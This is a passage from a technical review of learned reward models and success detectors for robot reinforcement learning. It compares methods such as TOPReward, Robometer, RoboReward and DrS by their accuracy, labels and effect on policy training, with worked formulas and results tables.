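Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold score at which a detector starts to answer "success", but ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the share of successes recognised against the share of failures wrongly passed as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

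Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a success and a failure, and the success scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

In the unfamiliar laboratories, *RoboJev* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.890 for the fine-tuned model and 0.900 for the starting model. A version fine-tuned without the penalty for changing the starting model's predictions reached only 0.847. RoboJev's ROC-AUC fell to 0.776 when it received only the final frames, so its predictions depend partly on how the attempt unfolded.

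A model that ranks episodes well can still give poor yes-or-no rewards. Robometer's model, tested on the same 459 episodes, had a ROC-AUC of 0.818 but a balanced accuracy of only 59.8% at a threshold of 0.5. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable in unfamiliar laboratories, where they were often too low. A fixed threshold of 0.85, like PAKT's, could reject many real successes there. Finding a better threshold requires some labelled episodes from the new laboratory.

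### Reading success from a model without training it

If much of the ability comes from the starting model, it may be possible to skip fine-tuning. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, used Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, without changing it. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The reward comes from the probability the model gives to "True" as its next token, the unit of text that a language model produces:

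r_t = log p("True" | video up to step t, instruction)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.60 as the mug approaches the coaster, the reward rises from about −3.9 to −0.5. The model doesn't have to output a number for the robot's progress, a task Chen and colleagues found open models do badly.

The reward depended on the instruction. For 150 successful episodes, it averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. A score that simply rose over time would have been the same in both cases.

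Chen and colleagues detect success by adding two measurements. For the first, they take the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" at points sampled in the video, average it over the last three points, and subtract its average over the first three. The second is the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to a separate question about the full video. Before adding the measurements, they standardize each one by subtracting its mean over the test episodes and dividing by its standard deviation.

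Suppose the True–False difference rises from −3 to 1, a gain of 4. If the average gain is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, this gain is 1 standard deviation above average and contributes 1 point. If the Yes–No measurement is 1.5 standard deviations above its own average, the final score is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

The test used 150 successful and 129 failed episodes. Qwen3-VL reached a ROC-AUC of 0.965 with 32 billion parameters and 0.939 with 8 billion. The success output of Robometer's 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on success labels, reached 0.930. These scores mean that, of the 19,350 possible pairs of a success and a failure, the larger Qwen3-VL model ranked about 680 wrongly and Robometer about 1,350.

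This result suggests that a detector may not need success labels for training. But Chen and colleagues still used labels to design the method, choosing the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes. The text around that word also matters. Formatting the prompt as a chat message cut the average correlation between score and time in successful episodes from 0.945 to 0.500 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A user would need labelled episodes to notice such a problem and to choose a threshold, which ROC-AUC does not specify.

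The mix of tasks in the test also limits the conclusion. The benchmark's 150 successful episodes on this type of robot cover 22 tasks and its failure set covers 23, but only six tasks appear in both. Most pairs therefore compare a success at one task with a failure at another, and differences between tasks may have affected the ranking. Training a robot requires a reward that separates good and bad attempts at the same task.

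Robometer's score also varies widely between tests. The same 4-billion-parameter model had a ROC-AUC of 0.930 in one test but 0.777 in RoboJev's evaluation on its familiar robot, although the two tests may have run the model differently. Qwen3-VL's lead of 0.035 on one set of episodes is therefore weak evidence that it would be better on another robot.

### Telling a near miss from a success

Chen and colleagues expect their scores to be noisy when success depends on small objects or precise alignment. This is a serious limitation for assembly, where a memory module a millimetre short of its slot can look almost the same as one fully inserted.

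*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models detect such differences. A critic, the paper's term for the model that evaluates the robot's options, receives two images and chooses the one that shows more progress. Some pairs show an earlier and a later moment of a successful attempt. Others show the same moment in a successful and a failed attempt that began with the same arrangement of objects. Guessing would be right half the time.

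On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Google's Gemini 3 judged only 54.7% of the pairs correctly. ROVER, a method that divides a task into subtasks before estimating progress, reached 72.1%. Existing methods averaged 73% accuracy when the images were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56% when they were one to five seconds apart. A test that contains mostly obvious failures can therefore overstate how well a detector would do on a precise task.

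Sudhakar and colleagues raised the accuracy to 93.6% by fine-tuning a smaller model on attempts by the policy that the critic would later guide. They needed only one success-or-failure label per attempt, because they paired successful attempts with failed ones and treated the image from the successful attempt as better than the image from the failed attempt at the same moment. These comparisons are unreliable at the start of the attempts, when the two images still look alike.

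Training on failed attempts was essential. A critic trained only on successes was 88.6% accurate overall, but it was 26% less accurate than the full critic at comparing a success with a failure. On six tasks absent from its training data, such as opening a drawer, the full critic averaged 74.0% accuracy, which is better than existing methods but well below its accuracy on familiar tasks.

A critic that compares images may recognise which of two memory modules is further into its slot but not whether either is fully inserted, and a success reward requires the second judgement.

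### Learning from different kinds of failure

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Adapt2Reward* that failures are hard to detect because collections of human videos show many different actions but seldom show people failing at them. A model trained on such videos can distinguish closing a drawer from opening one, yet still classify an attempt that leaves the drawer half open as a success.

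The method adds failed robot attempts and sorts them into three groups per task by visual similarity. For closing a drawer, one group contains mostly attempts where the robot never touches the drawer, another contains attempts where it closes the drawer and opens it again, and the last contains attempts where it reaches the drawer but does not finish. Each group gets its own failure description, a short set of learned numbers that the model processes together with the task's name.

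Training then makes a successful video match the plain task description better than the descriptions of other tasks or any of the failure descriptions. Suppose a video has a matching score of 3 for "closing drawer", 0 for one other task, and 2, 1 and 1 for the three kinds of failure. Without the failure descriptions, the correct description gets e³ / (e³ + e⁰), or 95% of the total, and training has little to improve. Including the failure descriptions lowers that share to 59%, so training continues to separate success from failure.

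In simulation, Yang and colleagues tested the model on four tasks for which it had no robot videos. The model scored predicted videos of possible movements, and the robot carried out the movement with the highest score. When the model was trained only on robot videos of three other tasks, the robot succeeded in 29.9% of attempts. Adding human videos of six tasks raised this to 69.3%, while the best earlier method reached 38.8% with the same number of human tasks. Human videos provided variety, and robot failures helped the model recognise when an attempt had gone wrong.

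Hand-written tests in the simulator, not people, produced the success and failure labels. The experiment therefore still needed reward code, but it shows that code written for a few tasks can provide labels for a detector that works on others.

### From recorded video to a reward

As with success classifiers, a detector that is accurate on recorded video may still make errors that a policy learns to exploit when trained on its output. Most uses of these detectors so far give policies little opportunity to do so.

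Du and colleagues used their detectors to select successful demonstrations and trained policies to imitate them. The policy trained on Flamingo's selection inserted a large gear in 30% of 100 episodes, compared with 33% for the policy trained on the purpose-built detector's selection. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though the purpose-built detector was 4 points more accurate in the familiar view. If a detector wrongly accepts a demonstration, the policy learns from one bad example, but it does not search for more states that the detector misjudges.

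Chen and colleagues also used demonstrations, giving more weight to steps that raised the reward. With their settings, a step's weight is 1.49 if the log-probability rises by 2 and 0.67 if it falls by 2. Across six real-robot tasks with ten trials each, the total score rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60, counting partial successes. The demonstrations again came from people, so the policy could not exploit the reward by finding odd new behaviour.

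Sudhakar and colleagues let their critic choose among five possible movements while the robot worked, using a video model's prediction of each movement's result. Successes at picking up a Lego block rose from 11 to 16 out of 50, while a critic trained without failures achieved 12. Across 18 simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, but the rate for moving an object from a counter to a stove fell from 69.6% to 56.8%. In the simulated tests, the simulator rather than a video model produced the images of each outcome, so errors in video prediction cannot explain the fall.

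None of these experiments used the detector's output as a reward for reinforcement learning. *RoboJev* includes software for doing so, but its developer has not yet trained a policy with it. The detector should be fast enough if it judges only the end of each episode. It takes about 0.26 seconds per episode on one high-end graphics card, so it could judge the 320 episodes of HIL-SERL's memory-module run in under 90 seconds.

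Yang and colleagues used their detector to train policies on 68 simulated tasks, although it had learned from robot videos of only 12. On most tasks, the policies did at least as well as those trained with a hand-written reward. However, the hand-written reward was a yes-or-no test, while the detector gave graded scores, so part of the advantage may come from the extra guidance in those scores rather than more accurate detection of success.

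The policies still learned less well when the scene changed. Policies trained to push a box onto a book succeeded in 93% of attempts under the original conditions, 81% when the detector's images came from a different camera angle, and 61% when there were unrelated objects on the table.

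## The case for labels that say more than success or failure

A success label doesn't distinguish between failures. If a robot arm is learning to put a mug on a coaster, an attempt that never touches the mug and one that leaves it a centimetre from the coaster both get a 0. If the first 20 attempts all fail, the algorithm can't use the labels to rank them, although a person watching the videos could easily tell which came closest.

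Information theory gives a rough measure of what a success-or-failure label leaves out. If a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the label carries about 0.47 bits of information on average, while a score from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.32 bits. The extra information is only useful if people apply the scores consistently and a model can learn them.

Another problem is that most recorded robot episodes are successful demonstrations. The main example is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. A model cannot learn to recognise failure from successes alone, so researchers who want richer labels also have to find or create unsuccessful attempts.

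### Curves and marked moments

Earlier researchers asked people for the extra detail directly. In *Scaling Data-Driven Robotics with Reward Sketching and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people draw a curve along the timeline of a robot video. The curve's height at each moment shows how close the robot is to completing the task.

The reward model learns mainly from the order of frames within a video. If the curve is clearly higher at one frame than at another, the model should score that frame higher by at least a margin m:

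L = max(0, m − [r(higher frame) − r(lower frame)])

With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.1, and scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give no loss. The exact height of the curve matters less, which helps if people draw steeper curves for some videos than for others.

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, used a simpler kind of mark in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their agents followed people's instructions in the Playhouse, a simulated house. Raters watched recordings and marked moments when an agent made progress towards its goal or moved away from it. The marks did not record whether the agent finally succeeded.

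The reward model gives a value U to everything that has happened up to a certain time. For a mark of progress, it compares a time before the mark with a time after it:

L = −log σ(U(after) − U(before))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If U rises by 1 across a mark of progress, the loss is 0.31. For a mark of regress, the two values of U swap places in the loss, so the same rise gives a loss of 1.31. The agents first learned by imitating people. After reinforcement learning with this reward, they reached 92% of human performance.

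Both methods require someone to watch whole recordings closely, which is impractical for a million episodes. More recent work therefore generates most of the detailed labels automatically.

### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues score the final state of an episode from 1 to 5.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
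| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | All requirements met |

A successful demonstration gets a 5. Lee and colleagues create lower-scoring examples by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove is a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot.

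Language models do this relabelling in four steps. GPT-5 mini first describes the video using one frame per second, then plans a different shortcoming for each score from 1 to 4. A small Qwen3 model writes the four instructions. Finally, GPT-5 mini checks them against the scoring rules, and the system starts again if the scores do not fit.

The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point. A video of the mug task might end with the mug halfway to the coaster. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too. To predict the score, the model has to use the instruction when only the instruction changes and the video when only the ending changes.

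The training set contains 45,072 scored episodes, and its information beyond success or failure comes mostly from software. People scored the 7,337 episodes from RoboArena, a collection of robot policy evaluations. They used a scale from 0 to 100, which Lee and colleagues convert to five levels. The other 84% of episodes are demonstrations or have scores generated by language models.

Lee and colleagues measured what the synthetic failures add by training a 4-billion-parameter model without them. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

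| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs the synthetic failures, because RoboArena covers only one kind of robot. But outside RoboArena, the benchmark's failures come from the same relabelling and shortening methods as the training data, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar examples. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the synthetic ones made almost no difference.

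### Yes or no, or five levels

Before building the dataset, Lee and colleagues ran a controlled test of different labels on Robomimic, a set of simulated arm tasks. They used three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. For each kind of label, they fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict it from video of a whole episode:

- success, as 0 or 1
- progress, as any value from 0 to 1
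- progress, as a score from 1 to 5

Each model then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The policy had already learned from demonstrations, and the algorithm improved it by choosing the noise from which the policy generates movements. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained policies with the simulator's own yes-or-no reward, which is always correct.

Averaged over three runs, policies trained with either progress model did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's reward. Policies trained with the success-label model did clearly worse. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and Lee and colleagues chose them because people can apply them more consistently.

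The weakness in this result seems to come from learning the yes-or-no judgement from video, rather than from yes-or-no rewards in general. The simulator's reward was also yes-or-no, and it worked well.

One possible reason is that progress labels give the model more information about each failure. Another is that the model's mistakes change the reward less on a graded scale. If a success model mistakes a near miss for a success, it gives a reward of 1 instead of 0, an error of the whole range. If a five-level model gives the same attempt a 5 instead of a 4, the error is only a quarter of the range.

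A further experiment could separate these explanations by training the model on five levels but rewarding the policy only when the model predicts a 5. If that worked well, graded labels would be useful for training the model even when the policy receives only a yes-or-no reward. Lee and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their progress labels came from the simulator, so they were perfectly consistent, which people's scores would not be.

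### Does a more accurate model train a better policy?

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes predicts how well it trains a policy. They ran reinforcement learning with the original model and with versions of the five-level model from different stages of its training. The more accurate models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance.

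That makes testing on recordings worthwhile but not sufficient. The correlation comes from versions of one model on three simulated tasks, and the wrong-drawer experiments showed that a good average can hide the particular mistake a policy learns to exploit.

The full benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot. Lee and colleagues used it to compare 22 models, including their own. The table gives the mean absolute error for some of them.

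| Model | Rank | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

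The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. GPT-5 mini may have an advantage because it helped create and check the synthetic examples. A person then reviewed every test episode and discarded those with a wrong score, but could not restore examples GPT-5 mini had already rejected.

RoboReward 8B's error also varied between datasets: it was 0.10 on one of moving objects and 1.39 on another in which two arms handle a towel. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate for a particular robot and task.

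On a real WidowX arm, Lee and colleagues compared rewards from RoboReward with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, and from a person. None of the policies had trained on the two tasks before. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, and the reward came at the end of the episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
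|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, score from 1 to 5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B, score from 1 to 5 | 50% | 80% |
| A person, 0 or 1 | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policy on both tasks, but the best results came from a person who only judged whether each attempt had succeeded. As in the Robomimic result, a reliable yes-or-no reward was enough, and the difficulty was getting a model to supply one. With 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and the person could partly be chance, especially for the drawer, where it was two attempts.

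Graded scores can also produce false positives. Gemini Robotics-ER gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel.

### Comparing attempts instead of scoring them

*Robometer* addresses the difficulty of giving progress scores to many failed attempts. Suppose one arm carries the mug towards the coaster and drops it, while another pushes it slowly in the wrong direction. A person may struggle to score either attempt but can still say that a successful one is better than both.

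Robometer therefore learns from comparisons as well as scores. It is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that predicts, for every frame of a video, progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. When it receives two videos, it also predicts which one does the task better.

For a demonstration, the progress target is the share of the video that has passed. If the model receives eight frames, the target is 0.25 at the second frame and 1 at the eighth. The model predicts probabilities for ten progress bins instead of a single number, and training splits each target between the two nearest bins. If a target is a quarter of the way from one bin's centre to the next, the first bin gets 75% of the probability and the second gets 25%.

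To compare two videos, the model gives the pair a score s, and σ(s) is the predicted probability that the first is better. The comparison loss is the same cross-entropy loss used for a success classifier, with a label of 1 if the first video is better and 0 if the second is. Training adds this loss to the losses for progress and success.

The pairs come from existing data, as the table shows.

| Pair | Which video is better | Progress target for the worse video |
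|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at the same task with different outcomes | The more successful one | Usually none |
| Videos of two different tasks, with one instruction | The one that matches the instruction | 0 throughout |
| A demonstration, and a version that runs partly or wholly backwards | The one that runs forwards | Falls as the video runs backwards |

As with Sudhakar and colleagues' critic, nobody has to judge these pairs, because success and failure labels show which attempt is better. Robometer's preferences therefore partly reuse those labels, and they let the model learn from failures without progress scores. Its training data, RBM-1M, contains over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures.

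### What each kind of supervision adds

The Robometer team tested each part separately, using three measures. The first is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The second is Kendall's τ, which measures whether the model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

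One attempt of each kind gives three pairs, so a model that orders two correctly and one incorrectly has a τ of 1/3. The third measure is the model's average final score for successes minus its average final score for failures. The table gives results on videos from scenes outside the training data, some with familiar kinds of robot and some with new ones.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Average gap between success and failure |
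|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

A model can track time in demonstrations very well and still be poor at telling failures from successes. The progress-only model tracked successful videos almost as well as the others, but its final scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.08 on average. Its τ implies that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 66% of the pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

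Of the kinds of pairs, leaving out the reversed videos lowered τ the most, from 0.64 to 0.48. Leaving out pairs from different tasks lowered it to 0.56, and leaving out attempts of different quality lowered it to about 0.59. When the model scored each video separately and compared the scores afterwards, instead of processing both videos together, τ was only 0.33.

Removing the success output lowered τ from 0.64 to 0.60 and the gap between success and failure from 0.32 to 0.27. Learning to predict success therefore slightly improved the progress scores.

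Robometer trained a version of its model only on RoboReward's dataset, to separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of data. On RoboRewardBench, this version's error was 0.75, compared with 0.85 for RoboReward's model of the same size. This is good evidence that comparisons and frame-by-frame progress provide useful training information beyond scores for whole episodes.

On a real Franka arm, the full Robometer model helped a pretrained policy raise its success rate from 20% to 85% at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table. With RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model, the policy reached 55%. On a two-stage task, putting toy corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

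These tests somewhat favour Robometer, because they used each model's output to guide the policy during the episode as well as to detect success, and RoboReward was trained only to score the end of an episode. But RoboReward's main fault in the bowl task matters in any use. It often gave full marks for handling the wrong object, which ended episodes early and rewarded the mistake.

### Progress, completion or comparison

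Robometer combines its kinds of supervision in one model. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, kept them apart, which allows a comparison of the resulting rewards. They fine-tuned three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model:

- The progress model scores the current image from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- The completion model gives 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
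- The comparison model receives an earlier and a later image, and gives +1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away.

The training examples come from 24 data sources, including robot demonstrations, videos of people handling objects, and simulations. Wu, Yuan and colleagues take 11 images from each episode, evenly spaced in time, and label them in order from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They assume that later images show more progress, so nobody scores the images by hand.

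The models are slow, so the system queries them only every few steps and reuses each reward until the next query. In simulated tasks outside the training data, training with any of the three rewards improved on a policy trained by imitation. The progress reward worked best of the three, but the simulator's own reward worked better. On four real tasks with two kinds of robot, imitation also worked better when it gave more weight to the demonstration steps that the progress model scored highly.

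The progress model did better than the completion model built from the same data, which supports graded rewards. The result is weaker evidence about human labels, because neither model learned from people's judgements of success.

The progress model was also not very accurate. Fine-tuning reduced its mean absolute error from 0.378 to 0.302 and raised the share of predictions within 0.2 of the label from 42% to 51%. If the test images are spread evenly over the 11 labels, always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.273, but would be useless as a reward. Mean absolute error is therefore a poor guide here. The comparison model improved even less. Its Kendall's τ rose from 0.257 to 0.296, which corresponds to choosing the right image about 65% of the time instead of 63%.

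### What progress is supposed to measure

Defenders of yes-or-no labels can reply that success has a clearer meaning than progress. People who disagree about whether a mug is on the coaster can look at its position, but to decide whether an attempt deserves a 3 or a 4, they also have to agree on which requirements are minor.

RoboReward's instructions show how much interpretation grading can require. If a robot puts an object in the right place but fails to keep a cloth underneath it, the attempt should get a 4, because the cloth is a minor requirement. If the relation between the main objects is wrong, the attempt should get at most a 3. Lee and colleagues preferred five levels to a continuous scale because five levels are easier to apply consistently, which is also a reason to prefer two levels to five.

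They did not measure how often people agree on the five scores. One person reviewed each test episode, saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's explanation, and only had to accept or reject the score. That is easier than choosing a score independently, and the explanation may have influenced the decision. People also disagree about success (human accuracy was about 88% on Du and colleagues' household tasks), but no study here measured both kinds of disagreement on the same videos.

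Progress can also be ambiguous even when everyone agrees on what happened. Suppose an arm carries the mug to within a centimetre of the coaster, then puts it back where it started. Under RoboReward's rule, only the final state counts, so the attempt gets a 1, the same as if the arm had never moved. A score based on the furthest point reached might give it a 4. *Robometer* notes this problem in RoboArena, where a person may have given credit for progress that the robot undid before the end of the video.

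In longer tasks, the right score can depend on how the instruction describes the steps. When Robometer was given only a brief instruction with a video of a robot making coffee, its predicted progress stalled or even fell. With a more detailed instruction, the predicted progress rose steadily through the same video.

Using elapsed time as the progress label requires no human scores, but the label then depends on the demonstrator's speed as well as the state of the task. If one person grasps the mug 2 seconds into a 10-second demonstration and another grasps it 6 seconds into a 12-second one, the same grasp is labeled 0.2 in the first video and 0.5 in the second. The label also keeps rising when a person pauses to think, even though the state of the task hasn't changed.

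Recordings also often continue after the task is finished. The Robometer team watched ten episodes from each data source to estimate when the task was complete, which was 70% of the way through the video in one source and 76% in another. Without a correction, a frame at that point showing a mug already on the coaster would be labeled only 70% or 76% complete. Robometer instead gives every later frame a target of 1, and for some sources with very irregular endings it uses the videos only for comparisons.

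These corrections took about two minutes per data source, because a person only had to recognise and mark the moment the task was done.

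## Whether a success signal alone teaches fast enough

The main argument for writing a dense reward by hand is that a policy that never succeeds learns nothing from a success signal, because every attempt gets the same reward. How much this matters depends on how often the policy succeeds by chance when training starts.

### How long the first success takes

Suppose a robot arm makes one attempt every 30 seconds. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, or 8.3 hours, and there is about a 37% chance that the arm still won't have succeeded by then. If each attempt has a 20% chance, the first success takes five attempts on average, or 2.5 minutes.

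Some algorithms learn by comparing the attempts in a batch, so they need at least one success and one failure in the same batch. If a batch has eight attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and the comparison then gives no signal.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average time to first success | Batches of 8 with both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
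| 0.1% | 8.3 hours | 0.8% |
| 1% | 50 minutes | 8% |
| 20% | 2.5 minutes | 83% |
| 50% | 1 minute | 99% |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 8% |

At 99%, the signal becomes rare again because most batches contain only successes.

A dense reward avoids the wait, because it can rank failed attempts by how close they came to the goal.

The wait also grows quickly with the number of stages in a task. If a task has three stages and the arm completes each by chance 1% of the time, it needs a million attempts on average, or 347 days. A simulator that runs 8,192 copies in parallel, like the one in the walking experiments, would need about 122 rounds of attempts. The argument for dense rewards is therefore strongest for real robots, but the positions that reward code needs are also hardest to obtain there.

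### Spreading one success over earlier steps

Once the arm has succeeded, the algorithm still has to work out which of its actions helped. This problem is called credit assignment. The usual solution is a value function, which many algorithms train with an update of this form:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the update. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 1, γ is 0.99, and the arm pushes the mug onto the coaster for a reward of 1. When the algorithm first goes through this episode in order, only the estimate for the last state before success changes, from 0 to 1. On the second pass, the estimate for the state before that rises to 0.99, and on the third pass, the estimate for the state one step earlier rises to 0.98.

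The algorithm can repeat these passes on stored experience, so it can learn about many steps from one success without moving the arm again. But before the first success, every term in the brackets is 0, so repeating the passes doesn't change the estimates.

Example-based control provides successes from the start. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, the user supplies 200 examples of finished states per task, such as an open drawer, and the agent never receives a reward. The method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier C with this loss:

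L = (1 − γ) CE(C(s\*, a\*), 1) + (1 + γw) CE(C(s, a), γw / (1 + γw))

w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

CE(C, y) is the cross-entropy loss for output C and target y. The state s\* is a success example, and a\* is an action that the current policy might take there. The agent's own experience supplies the consecutive states s and s′, and a and a′ are the actions in them. The ratio C / (1 − C) estimates the chance of later success, with distant successes counting for less.

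Suppose the classifier outputs 0.2 for the next step, so w is 0.25. With γ = 0.99, the target for the current step is 0.2475 / 1.2475, or about 0.198, which corresponds to a chance of 0.2475. The estimated chance falls by 1% for each step further from success, as in an ordinary value function. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high C.

On seven simulated manipulation tasks, RCE did better than VICE and several other methods that learn from examples. It learned to hammer a nail and to pick objects from a bin, while the other methods made no progress on either task. When given camera images, it learned two reaching tasks and made progress at clearing an object off a table, but it did poorly on image versions of the harder tasks.

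RCE reduces the problem of reaching a first success, but the agent still has to visit states that connect its starting position to the examples. The experiments also do not show whether RCE learns as fast as an agent trained with a hand-written reward, because they used the benchmark's own rewards only to measure the results.

The choice of examples can also affect which successes the policy learns to reach. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* describes a person who usually puts objects on an eye-level shelf, while the robot mostly reaches the lowest shelf. The method may then treat the eye-level shelf as more successful, although both are acceptable and the lowest is easier for the robot.

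### Learning a dense reward from successes and failures

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), short for "dense reward learning from stages", turns episode outcomes into a dense reward that new agents can reuse. In its simplest form, a classifier learns to separate states in successful episodes from states in failed ones. A state close to completing the task appears more often in successful episodes, so the classifier tends to score it higher.

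Unlike VICE's classifier, this one remains useful as a reward after training, because it always compares successes with failures.

For longer tasks, the user also writes short tests that identify the current stage. For a cabinet door, these tests check whether the robot has grasped the handle, whether the door is open far enough, and whether it has stopped moving. Each stage k has its own classifier f, with this loss:

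Lₖ = −E₊[log σ(fₖ(s))] − E₋[log(1 − σ(fₖ(s)))]

E₊ is the average over states from episodes that got beyond stage k, E₋ is the average over states from episodes that did not, and σ turns a score into a probability. The reward for reaching state s′ in stage k is:

R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(fₖ(s′))

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the reward is between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. A later stage always gives a higher reward, and the classifier guides the robot within each stage. For example, if a movement in stage 1 raises the classifier's score from 0.5 to 1.5, the reward rises from 1.15 to 1.30.

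Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of simulated objects, then used them to train new agents from scratch on other objects. They compared the results with those from the ManiSkill benchmark's hand-written dense rewards.

| Task | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects | DrS against the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it to a point in mid-air | 74 | About 1,600 | Comparable |
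| Turn a faucet | 10 | 50 | Comparable |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | No claim of equal performance |

DrS did better on all three tasks than using the stage number alone as the reward. VICE-RAQ never succeeded, even with unlimited checks of the true success condition. Mu and colleagues suggest that a classifier that only recognises finished states gives too little guidance when most states are far from success. VICE-RAQ had learned three tasks on a real robot arm, so its performance depends heavily on the task.

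The comparison between DrS and the hand-written rewards is mostly fair. Each reward trained the same algorithm on the same objects, with five runs per task. But the comparison leaves out the experience DrS needed to learn its reward. Learning the reward also required 100 to 200 demonstrations per kind of task, from an agent that had already learned to succeed.

The comparison with the stage number alone is less fair. The discount factor was 0.8, so a reward 20 steps away counted for about 1% of its value, compared with 82% at 0.99. The lower discount factor probably puts sparse rewards at a disadvantage.

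DrS saved a lot of engineering work. The hand-written reward for the cabinet door task has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers, and it took ManiSkill's developers over a month. DrS's stage tests have seven lines and one adjustable number. But they are also hand-written and have access to the simulator's state, so DrS combines both approaches.

The stages were also essential for producing a dense reward that new agents could learn from. On the pick-and-place task, Mu and colleagues trained a version that had demonstrations but only the final success signal. The first agent reached about the same success rate as with the full method, but the resulting reward failed to train new agents.

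### Policies that can already do part of the task

Demonstrations speed up learning from a success signal because they raise the success rate before reinforcement learning starts. HIL-SERL's policies, for example, never succeeded without demonstrations or corrections. Imitating even a few demonstrations might raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 20%, which would cut the average wait for a first success from hours to minutes.

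Many recent robot policies start from much more than a few demonstrations. A vision-language-action model (VLA), for example, is a policy built on a vision-language model. It takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers first train it on recordings of many tasks, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task they want.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, tested how far outcomes alone could improve such a policy. Simulator code judged each attempt, and every action in a successful attempt got a reward of 1 while every action in a failed attempt got 0. There was no value function. Instead, the policy made eight attempts from the same starting situation, and the algorithm calculated an advantage for each attempt i:

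Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

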